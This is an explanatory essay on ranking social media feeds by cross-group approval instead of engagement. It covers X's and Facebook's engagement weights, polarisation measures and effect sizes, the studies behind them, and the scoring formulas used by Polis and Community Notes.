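# Ranking social media feeds by approval across opposing groups instead of by engagement

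## How feeds score posts and how polarisation is measured

A social media feed is the list of posts a person scrolls through on a service such as Facebook, Reddit or X (formerly Twitter). A feed has far more posts to choose from than anyone will read, so a program decides which ones come first. Most services rank posts by engagement, meaning measurable actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Some researchers want feeds to reward cross-group approval instead, meaning approval of the same post by people from groups that usually disagree. Ranking meant to increase understanding and trust across divides is called bridging-based ranking, and rewarding cross-group approval is its most common form. A major hope is that it would make political opponents dislike each other less. Judging whether it could requires knowing how feeds order posts and how surveys measure dislike.

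### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

X publishes code for its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient example. According to the description that X (2026) released in May, one component collects recent posts from the accounts a person follows, and another searches the rest of the platform for posts that fit the person's past behaviour. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and anything from accounts the person has blocked or muted. A machine-learning model then takes each remaining post and estimates how likely this particular person is to like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, linger over it, mute its author, report it, and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a number called a weight and adds up the results:

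score of a post = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The feed puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that the viewer would probably report ranks lower. A feed's scoring objective is the quantity that its ordering of posts is designed to maximise, in this case the weighted sum.

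In August 2026 X published a fuller release of its code. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* (2026) reports that this release also includes the system that filters problematic content. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a walk through the code, counts about sixty predictions for every post. The system scores a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 and shows 35. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234.

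The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities. The number of likes or reports a post has already collected does not enter this sum. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.025 to the score, the report takes away 0.0234, and the two nearly cancel. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. Some people divided 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. After computing the sum, the program makes a few corrections. For example, it multiplies the score of the second post by the same author by 0.625, and the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75.

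Any list of weights goes out of date quickly. Mick, who reads each release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026) that the weight on a "not interested" tap went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, and that a like now carries 0.708. The preference for replies over likes is older and more stable. According to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the code Twitter released in 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, and a like half the weight of a retweet.

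*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, gives a practical reason for ranking posts by engagement. A company may care about revenue, whether users come back next month, and perhaps civic goals, but a program can't use these directly to decide whether to show a particular post to a particular person now. It can use engagement, because every post on the screen produces immediate feedback. Engagement is a stand-in for what the company wants, and the choice of stand-in affects what spreads. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading thumbnails became widespread. The company then switched to expected watch time.

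### Facebook's weights of 2018

The best-documented case of a company changing its weights is Facebook's. In January 2018 its head of News Feed, Adam Mosseri, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and family. Facebook internally called the new measure "meaningful social interactions". Two Wall Street Journal reporters, Hagey and Horwitz, used internal documents to publish the point values in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned thirty. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

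Facebook based these numbers partly on research. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a wire report carried by the television station KEYT. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that Facebook valued an emoji reaction at five times a like because it believed that a post that drew a reaction had made a stronger emotional impression than one that drew only a like. The company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and Hagey and Horwitz report that people inside the company feared users might eventually stop using Facebook.

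Two invented posts show how much a weight can affect ranking. One is a friend's holiday photo, with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment from a viewer. The other is an attack on a politician, with a 10% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. A like is worth one point throughout.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
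|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Attack on a politician | 10% | 3% | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.00 |

The photo ranks first if a comment is worth five points, and the attack ranks first if a comment is worth thirty. The order flips at exactly ten. The viewer's tastes are the same in both columns. The score also doesn't depend on what the comment would say, so an insult adds as much as congratulations.

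In autumn 2018, after Facebook changed its ranking, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to the company that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was doing best. He cited a list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of that year. But Facebook's data scientists also wrote in a memo that the change had had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. One Polish party told the company's researchers that it had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones, and blamed the new ranking. This is decent evidence about what publishers and parties chose to produce,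 but it doesn't show whether readers came to dislike each other more. A Facebook spokesman pointed out to the Journal that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. Facebook has since changed the values, and *How Facebook Fills the Feed* records that it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

Bridging-based ranking can keep this scoring system and change what goes into the sum. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) give a simplified comparison in *Bridging Systems*. Engagement-based ranking raises a post in a person's feed when similar people like it, whatever dissimilar people think of it. Bridging-based ranking puts a post that both parties like at the top and the most divisive post at the bottom. A post that pleases about a third of each side could therefore rank above one that pleases 60% of one side and 5% of the other, though the result depends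 on which of several formulas the platform uses. A platform could also mix the two objectives, giving more weight to approval from opposing groups and less to total attention. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that more weight on one means less on the other by definition, but they leave open how much engagement a platform would actually lose.

### Two kinds of polarisation

Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups' policy positions, such as how far apart Democrats and Republicans are on abortion or immigration. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other side. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, voters of two parties might want nearly the same tax rates and still not want each other as neighbours.

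Researchers who work on bridging mostly try to reduce the second kind, affective polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the feeds of 9,386 people around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers regard disagreement as a normal part of democracy that does harm when it hardens into hostility between camps. They cite research linking affective polarisation to political intolerance, lower social trust and governments that struggle to compromise, but acknowledge that other scholars find only limited evidence that it leads people to support violence or give up on democratic norms.

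Researchers usually measure polarisation with the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. Someone who gives their own side 70 and the other side 30 has a gap of 40 degrees, close to the average of 40.4 among participants in Stray and colleagues' study.

The gap between two ratings can shrink in more than one way. If a respondent rates their own side 70 and the other side 30, the gap is 40. It falls to 30 if they warm to the other side and rate it 40. It also falls to 30 if they sour on their own side and rate it 60, even though their view of the other side hasn't improved. Both ratings are therefore worth checking where a study reports them.

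Researchers therefore ask about more than how warmly people feel towards each party. Stray and colleagues included a second question in their polarisation index, on how comfortable people are having friends from each party. They also asked whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful", a standard question about social trust. To measure empathy, they asked whether people find it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view. To measure support for political violence, they asked how far it is justified for respondents' own party to use violence to pursue its goals. The extra questions are there because a warmer rating is easy to give. If a new feed changed thermometer ratings but not trust, empathy or attitudes to violence, it would be reasonable to doubt that it had changed much that matters. Because the link between affective polarisation and violence is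 disputed, a researcher who cares about violence has to ask about it directly.

### Reading an effect of 0.03 standard deviations

These questions use different scales, some from 0 to 100 and others from 1 to 7, so researchers compare effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the thermometer gap averaged 40 degrees with an SD of about 35, so gaps of 5 and 75 degrees were both quite ordinary.

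On that scale, an effect of 0.03 SD is about one degree, so the person with a gap of 40 now has a gap of 39. In a bell-shaped distribution, a shift of that size moves someone from the middle to roughly the 51st percentile. The effect is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved by one degree, or that one person in twenty moved by twenty degrees and the rest didn't change. One degree is very small for an individual but larger relative to the national trend. By the figure that Stray and colleagues use, the American gap has widened by around 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so a one-degree reduction reverses more than a year and a half of widening.

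When effects are this small, whether a study can detect them depends on its design and the size of its error. A randomised experiment assigns participants to versions of the feed by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. The control group keeps the ordinary feed and shows what would have happened anyway, which is especially important when a presidential election falls in the middle of the study. The standard error indicates how far an estimate would typically be from the true value because of chance in who took part and which group they were assigned to. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

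Stray and colleagues tested five rankers, which are programs that reorder, add or remove posts in a feed. Their main result was that, averaged over the five, their polarisation index fell by 0.027 SD, with a standard error of 0.012. The 95% interval therefore runs from a fall of about 0.051 to a fall of about 0.003. Because this interval excludes zero, the result is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the true effect could be nearly twice as large as the estimate or too small to matter.

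The thermometer gap alone fell by 1.48 degrees, with a standard error of 0.786. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 3 degrees to a rise of about 0.1, so it just includes zero. The evidence for this fall is therefore weaker than the evidence for the change in the index, which also draws on the friendship answers. Multiplying the index by 35 does not convert it to degrees, because it averages several answers that the researchers first put on a common scale.

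Testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If a new feed had no effect and researchers tested ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one would look significant would be about 40%. The standard protection is preregistration, in which researchers publish the outcomes they will test and their methods before the experiment starts, so that they cannot pick out only the significant results afterwards. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes, including the polarisation index.

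## The case for rewarding approval from opposing groups

The argument for bridging-based ranking concerns the people who write posts at least as much as the people who read them. Its fullest early statement is Ovadya (2022), *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center. Ovadya argues that people can turn attention into money, votes or status, so a program that decides which posts millions of people see also determines which kinds of behaviour are rewarded. He adds that humans have good evolutionary reasons to listen when someone warns that an enemy threatens their family, even if the warning is false. Divisive and sensational posts therefore draw clicks and replies. Engagement-based ranking then gives these posts still more attention, so anyone who wants attention has a reason to write more of them. A careful, qualified article draws less engagement, so the program shows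 it to fewer people.

If that is right, changing the reward should change what people write. Ovadya and Thorburn open their paper with a passage from the sociologist Chris Bail's *Breaking the Social Media Prism*, which imagines a platform where people gain status by appealing to both parties instead of by "clever takedowns of political opponents". Ovadya gives the example of two articles about immigration, one that leaves readers ranting and one that helps each side understand the other. An engagement score gives the second article no advantage. Ovadya hopes that rewarding it would free politicians from tailoring what they say to the algorithm and make careful journalism more profitable. He also expects platforms to need less moderation, since people would post less hatred if it stopped getting attention.

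Ovadya concedes in his notes that researchers disagree about how much recommendation systems increase division, partly because companies share so little data. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that the choice of ranking matters. He also accepts that cable news and radio may have divided Americans more than social media has. He responds that social media also pulls broadcasters towards the extremes, and that a ranking formula may be easier to change than a television industry. Much of his report's urgency comes from the idea that there may be a level of division beyond which a democracy stops functioning. He cites simulations that produce such tipping points, which are weak evidence for a claim about real countries.

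### Why a chronological feed would not be enough

A chronological feed, which ignores engagement and shows the newest posts first, rewards frequent posting, because the people who post most often appear at the top most often. A feed that ranks posts can at least limit how many it shows from one person. Sorting by time also does nothing to put a post that calms a dispute above one that inflames it. Ovadya agrees that switching to a chronological feed would break one harmful feedback loop, but points to WhatsApp and text messaging in Kenya, India and Brazil, where messages arrive in order of time and many of the same problems occur.

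People forward alarming messages on WhatsApp without any ranking to encourage them. This supports his view that removing engagement from the formula is not enough, but it also suggests that ranking is only part of the cause and that a better ranking would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Another problem with chronological order is that it works only where people have chosen accounts to follow, so it cannot determine which video YouTube should suggest next or what a newcomer who follows nobody should see. Ovadya raises a related objection to letting each user pick a ranking. Someone who picks a calmer feed may enjoy it more, but a politician still gains from an attack as long as enough other people keep the old feed. He would let users choose, provided every option includes some counterweight to divisive incentives.

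### Three patterns that a platform could reward

A program cannot observe mutual understanding, so it needs something measurable to stand in for it. Ovadya and Thorburn consider three patterns.

The term *diverse approval* means approval across opposing groups, as distinct from majority approval. If all 70 left-wing readers in a group of 100 approve of a post and none of the 30 right-wing readers do, the post has 70% approval overall but no diverse approval. Readers can also approve of a post without agreeing with it, for example when they like the way an opponent makes a point but still reject the point.

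A post's ratings show *response bimodality* when most sit at the two ends of the scale and few in the middle, which means the post has split its audience. Some researchers trained a model to classify rating charts as polarised or not, using charts that experts had labelled. A platform could use such a model to rank posts that split their audience below other posts.

*Exposure diversity* means showing people posts from sources they don't normally see, in the hope of getting them out of a bubble of like-minded accounts. It doesn't take into account how people react to those posts.

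Three invented posts, which readers rate from 1 to 5, bring out the differences.

| Post and its ratings | Diverse approval | Response bimodality | Exposure diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on flood repairs: most people on both sides give 4 or 5 | Ranks high | Ranks high | Depends on whether the source is new to the reader |
| Notice of a committee meeting: nearly everyone gives 3 | Ranks low | Ranks high | Depends on whether the source is new to the reader |
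| Senator's attack on the other party: the senator's side gives 5, the other side gives 1 | Ranks low | Ranks low | Ranks high for readers in the party under attack |

Response bimodality scores universal indifference as well as universal approval. Exposure diversity has a worse fault, because it could send the senator's attack to the people it insults. Ovadya and Thorburn call the validity of exposure diversity questionable, citing research suggesting that indiscriminately showing people posts from the other side can make relations worse. They also note that several studies looked for bubbles created by algorithms and did not find them. A company that rewarded exposure diversity might see that measure rise and think it had succeeded while its users came to dislike each other more.

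Diverse approval became the favourite for several reasons. Ovadya and Thorburn draw on the idea of a "surprising validator", someone who endorses a post despite usually disagreeing with its author. Such an endorsement is thought to signal accuracy and good faith, and it may lead onlookers to reconsider. The method also needs only a record of who reacted to what, so it can work in languages that software handles badly. Ovadya observes that the harms are often greatest where those languages are spoken. Platforms had also already tried it. In Nieman Lab's *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023), Thorburn and Ovadya call it the most widely implemented approach to bridging. They describe leaked Facebook documents about a test in which comments that pleased diverse audiences were of higher quality and "much less likely" to be reported for bullying, hate or incitement.

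In that test, diverse approval picked out better comments, but the test didn't measure whether reading them improves anyone's view of their opponents. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that the evidence for all three patterns is limited, and they distinguish signals known to cause bridging from signals only thought to be associated with it. Diverse approval is in the second group. A platform that rewarded it might fill up with cat videos, which nearly everyone likes, and leave political discussion as it was. Such a feed would not do what Ovadya and Thorburn want from bridging, which is to make conflict more constructive without requiring consensus.

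### Does engagement ranking favour divisive posts?

The argument depends on this premise, which is hard to test, since angry posts may collect more likes simply because people choose to follow angry accounts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each participant, and the researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that participant followed. Participants then went through all the posts in random order, judging the author's emotions, their own emotions and whether they wanted to see similar posts. For political posts, they also judged the post's leaning,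 whether the author was hostile to the other side, and how the post made them feel about each side.

| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger that authors expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Strength of partisan leaning, political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side, political posts | +0.24 |
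| Reader's feeling about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

These results are good evidence for the premise on Twitter at that time. Milli and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, and the effects in the table remain statistically significant after correction for the 26 outcomes they tested. The pattern was similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the posts. The researchers had expected the engagement-based feed to leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies keep whatever brings users back, but it left people feeling more of every emotion they were asked about, including anger.

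The last row matters most for the choice of objective because it shows that time spent is a poor guide to which political posts people want. Participants rated the political posts selected by the engagement-based feed as less welcome than those they would have seen in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed.

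The −0.17 SD figure measures how people said they felt immediately after reading individual posts, not a lasting change in their thermometer ratings. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and participants answered questions about twenty posts in a row, whereas people normally scroll past most posts.

Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on what people said they wanted. They took the roughly twenty posts that each participant had judged, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. However, most of the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ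 significantly from those under Twitter's ranking.

This is probably the study's best argument for cross-group approval, although Milli and colleagues did not test it. Readers may approve of attacks on people they dislike, but the people attacked rarely would, so requiring their approval too would screen out most of those posts. The researchers did try a simpler fix: when a participant had scored several posts equally, they put the less hostile ones first instead of ordering them at random. That greatly reduced the hostile posts without giving people more from their own side. However, they had only about twenty posts per person, about half of them picked by Twitter's engagement-based ranking. With a platform's full supply, people might have found civil posts from the other side that they were glad to read.

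In a newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (PNAS, August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the X feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants stated how much they cared about each of 19 basic human values from a standard list, such as tradition, caring, obedience to rules and concern for nature. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then tested which posts the "For You" feed was more likely to show, counting only posts from accounts the person followed, so new accounts that X adds to the feed cannot explain the result.

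The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Participants' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people broadly follow accounts that share their outlook. The correlation between participants' values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15. Suppose a woman cares most about helping others and least about tradition. The accounts she follows mostly post about helping others, but the feed tends to raise their occasional posts about tradition. The negative correlation was weak on average, and it was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

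Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies mislead X's ranking system about what people want to see. Participants mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. Their replies matched less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), which would make sense if people often reply to argue. Because X weights replies heavily, its system could respond to an argument by showing the person more of what they argued against. The researchers say this mechanism still needs a causal test. They had 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement was replies. If that share holds in the labelled data, the finding rests on about 65 replies.

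Epstein and colleagues measured how well posts matched readers' values, although Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, presented their study as evidence about posts designed to enrage. A vicious post about the other party may match a reader's values perfectly, and a warm post about church and family may clash with them without attacking anyone. The study supports the claim that engagement is a poor proxy for what people endorse. The audit by Milli and colleagues is much better evidence for the claim that engagement favours hostility.

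X may also have changed since 2024. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *斯坦福大学研究*, reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company has adjusted its algorithm and cut recommendations of rage-inducing posts by an order of magnitude. The article includes no data to support this.

### Do authors write what the ranking rewards?

Both studies examine which existing posts a feed selects. Ovadya's larger claim is that ranking also changes what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary without new data, calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" in which people who post learn which messages spread, and this changes the supply available to everyone. Clementson thinks this explains how feeds could do serious harm even though experiments on readers have had mixed results. Changing people's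 Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, while a later experiment found that X's algorithm shifted some opinions. Each experiment compared readers with different feeds, so neither could measure how years of ranking had changed the posts in all of them.

The argument that ranking changes what people write is logically sound. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about their own baseline. If authors had already learned to write for the algorithm, the chronological feed was angrier than it would otherwise have been, and the comparison understates the total effect. But no null result among readers could refute this argument, so it needs separate evidence, and the evidence that ranking changes what authors write is much weaker than the evidence that it changes which posts readers see.

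The evidence is strongest for the claim that social media rewards partisan attacks with engagement. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, who received far more engagement for partisan attacks than for describing their legislative achievements. That alone doesn't establish that the reward changed anyone's behaviour, or that ranking caused the extra engagement. Followers might engage with attacks just as much in a chronological feed.

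Much of the evidence for adaptation is testimony, like the Polish party's complaint to Facebook. Ovadya and Thorburn also mention people who write online messages for politicians and say they need inflammatory language to compete. These people know their trade, but they also have a motive to blame the platform for their own choices. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, review more systematic research on ordinary users. They conclude that people quickly learn from likes to share attention-grabbing posts, whether or not the posts are accurate, and that this sharing can become a habit. They propose adding a "Trust" button, and report experiments in which users favoured accurate posts when giving Trusts. This supports the idea that a different reward can encourage different behaviour. However, the research concerns accuracy rather than approval from opposing groups, and people learn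 more directly from a button they see and press than from a change in a hidden formula.

The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that the feedback audiences give to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. If he is right, Ovadya is right to focus on this feedback, but changing the ranking may be a weaker remedy than it appears. An author whose followers applaud every attack would still get applause, though from fewer people.

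The last step in the argument, that rewarding bridging posts will lead people to write more of them, has the least support. Ovadya and Thorburn treat the size of this effect as an open question and allow that the reward might not work at all. Authors could respond by explaining their position to opponents or by no longer posting about politics. Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand volunteers, as Stray and colleagues did, can't settle this, because an author with a million followers loses almost nothing when a few of them see a different feed, and so has no reason to write differently. A proper test would have to change the ranking for most of an author's audience, perhaps by switching whole communities or countries at random, and then compare what people there chose to post.

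## How a cross-group approval score is computed

To rank posts by cross-group approval, a platform has to decide which divide matters, where each user stands on it, and which action counts as approval. It then has to combine the groups' approval rates into one number, estimate that number for posts that few people have seen, and weigh it against engagement. Any of these choices can change which post comes first.

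Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each, and everyone sees two posts. Post P gets likes from 70% of A and 10% of B, for a total of 80. Post Q gets likes from 38% of A and 34% of B, for a total of 72. A feed that counts likes puts P first.

### Choosing the divide and placing people on it

The simplest way to find out which group people belong to is to ask them. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Participants gave their demographic details when they joined, and the organisers looked for statements that Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would all support. Anyone can understand and check such groups. But somebody has to choose the divide in advance, and no single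 question works for a worldwide platform. Political party works in the United States, but religion, language or region may matter more elsewhere.

The alternative is to learn the divide from people's reactions. If some users keep approving of the same posts and other users keep rejecting them, a program can place the two sets of users at opposite ends of a scale without anyone labeling the ends. This works in any country, but the program finds whatever disagreement is largest in the data. On a service where people mostly react to posts about football, the main divide might be between fans of two clubs.

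Errors in assigning people to groups tend to favour divisive posts. Suppose a program puts ten members of A into B by mistake, and ten of B into A. The group labelled B now contains 90 real members, nine of whom like P, and ten members of A, seven of whom like it. Its apparent approval of P rises from 10% to 16%, while its apparent approval of Q hardly changes, so P looks more like a bridging post than it is.

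### Choosing the action that counts as approval

A like can mean that a post is true, funny, well put or written by a friend. X faced this ambiguity in 2025, when it began a pilot to find posts that people with different perspectives like. Social Media Today reported that the app used early likes to pick out posts, then asked some Community Notes contributors (volunteers who write and rate factual notes on posts) to rate them. The ratings did not affect how widely X showed a post. Engadget's *X tests... centrism* lists some of the possible answers, including "it makes a meaningful point", "it's funny" and "it doesn't interest me". A platform that counted "it's funny" as approval would probably promote many more jokes than one that counted only "it makes a meaningful point".

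Platforms also have to decide how to interpret a lack of response. An approval rate is the number of people who approve of a post divided by the number who had the chance to, and in a feed most people scroll past most posts without pressing anything. They may dislike a post, or they may not have read it. Asking people whether they approve removes some of the doubt, but it interrupts them.

The score also depends on who sees the post. If a feed shows P only to members of B who already follow accounts popular with A, their reactions will make P look better liked in B than it is. X's pilot at least addressed this problem by asking contributors with a wide range of viewpoints.

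### Combining the groups' approval rates

The minimum rule scores a post by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least:

minimum score = the lowest of the groups' approval rates

P scores 0.10 and Q scores 0.34, so Q comes first. Konya and colleagues call this rule "max-min agreement" and used it as one of their two tests for common ground. Another option is to multiply the rates:

product score = approval rate in A × approval rate in B

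P then scores 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, and Q scores 0.38 × 0.34, or about 0.13. Q still scores higher, but the two rules count additional likes differently. Under the minimum rule, one more like for P from a member of A doesn't change P's score. Under the product rule it raises the score, but a like from B raises it seven times as much, because B's rate is multiplied by 0.70 and A's by only 0.10.

The minimum and the product can rank posts differently. A third post liked by 90% of A and 30% of B would rank below Q by the minimum (0.30 to 0.34) but above it by the product (0.27 to 0.13). Both rankings seem defensible, since the minimum protects the less satisfied group and the product also gives credit for higher approval in the other.

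Both rules use the approval rate within each group, so group size doesn't affect their scores, though it does affect total likes. The table repeats the example with the same approval rates but different group sizes.

| Score | P | Q | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total likes, 100 people in A and 100 in B | 80 | 72 | P |
| Total likes, 900 in A and 100 in B | 640 | 376 | P |
| Total likes, 100 in A and 900 in B | 160 | 344 | Q |
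| Average of the two groups' rates, any sizes | 0.40 | 0.36 | P |
| Minimum, any sizes | 0.10 | 0.34 | Q |
| Product, any sizes | 0.07 | 0.13 | Q |

A platform could average the two groups' approval rates to stop the larger group from dominating. This gives the groups equal weight but doesn't require approval from both. P would still rank first, because its strong approval in A makes up for its weak approval in B.

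### Polis: sorting voters into groups

Polis is open-source software for public consultations, best known for its use in Taiwan. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software turns those votes into groups and a score.

The program starts with a table that has a row for each voter and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where a voter hasn't voted on a statement, the program fills in the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which voters differ most, and places voters on a flat map along those directions, so that people who vote alike end up near each other. The program tries dividing the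 map into two to five clusters and keeps the number that best separates the clusters.

For each group, Polis estimates agreement with a statement as follows:

smoothed agreement = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

The extra 1 and 2 stop a few votes from producing an extreme result. If two people in a group vote and both agree, the estimate is 3/4 instead of 1. If 70 out of 100 agree, the correction only lowers the estimate from 0.7 to 71/102, or 0.696. Polis multiplies the groups' estimates together, and Small and colleagues call the product "group-aware consensus" (also known as group-informed consensus). If likes count as agreement and everything else counts as a vote without agreement, P scores 0.075 and Q scores 0.131.

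A platform would need to change this formula before using it in a feed. With no votes, each group's estimate is one half, so a new post scores 0.25 and ranks above both P and Q. That default is reasonable on Polis, where *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) found that about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. People like a far smaller share of the posts in a feed, so the starting estimate would have to be closer to the usual like rate.

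A cross-group approval score also depends on how voters are sorted into groups, as Gelauff's analysis of 119 Polis consultations shows. Polis sorts voters into two to five groups, so it cannot treat them all as a single group. Of the consultations that reported the number of groups, about 75% had two. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes for 112 consultations, the number changed in 42 of them, usually upwards. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the order of events can affect the grouping. Gelauff does not argue that the recalculated numbers are better, but a score that multiplies approval across groups, or takes the lowest group's approval, will change when the number of groups does.

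Splitting a group can lower a post's minimum approval but never raise it. Suppose B in the example is really two groups of 50, and 60% of one and 8% of the other approve of Q. B's overall approval of Q is still 34%, but Q's minimum falls from 0.34 to 0.08. If 10% of each half approve of P, P now wins under the minimum rule, though Q still wins on the product, 0.018 to 0.007.

Konya and colleagues divided participants by age, gender and religiosity as well as by population. A statement that had support on both sides of the main conflict could then fail the minimum rule because one small subgroup had low predicted agreement, and that prediction might be wrong. They therefore accepted statements that passed either the minimum rule or a second test taken from Community Notes.

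### Community Notes: separating viewpoint from helpfulness

Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Contributors write notes, other contributors rate them as helpful or not, and X shows a note to everyone only if it scores well enough. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the method under the system's original name. It never asks for anyone's politics. It uses matrix factorisation, which learns from a table of ratings where each person and each note lies on a scale of viewpoints. The predicted rating is:

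predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous the individual rater is. The factors are positions on the scale of viewpoints, and either end of the scale can be the positive one. If a note has a factor of 0.5, the last term adds 0.5 to the prediction for a rater at +1 and subtracts 0.5 for a rater at −1.

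X uses the note intercept as a note's score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes the intercept as roughly the average approval left in the note's ratings after subtracting from each one the overall mean, the rater's generosity and the part that viewpoint explains.

The program searches for the values that bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, with a penalty, called regularisation, for values far from zero. In the published formula, the penalty is 0.15 on a squared intercept and 0.03 on a squared factor, so an intercept is penalised five times as heavily as a factor of the same size. When either a good note or a shared viewpoint could explain a set of favourable ratings, explaining them by viewpoint adds less penalty, so the program attributes most of the approval to viewpoint.

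A note with 20 ratings shows the effect. If the overall mean is fixed at 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and members of A are fixed at +1 and members of B at −1, the published formula gives these results.

| Ratings of the note | Note factor | Note intercept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from A, all "helpful" | 0.67 | 0.13 | Needs more ratings |
| 10 from A, all "helpful"; 10 from B, all "not helpful" | 0.50 | 0.30 | Needs more ratings |
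| 10 from A and 10 from B, all "helpful" | 0.00 | 0.79 | Helpful |

In the first row, every rating is 0.8 above the mean. The factor and the intercept could each explain that gap, but the penalties lead the model to assign five-sixths of it to the factor. In the last row, the factor can't explain the approval because raising the predicted ratings for A would lower them equally for B, so the intercept has to account for it. Wojcik and colleagues label a note "helpful" if its intercept is 0.40 or more, "not helpful" if it is −0.08 or less, and "needs more ratings" if it falls in between.

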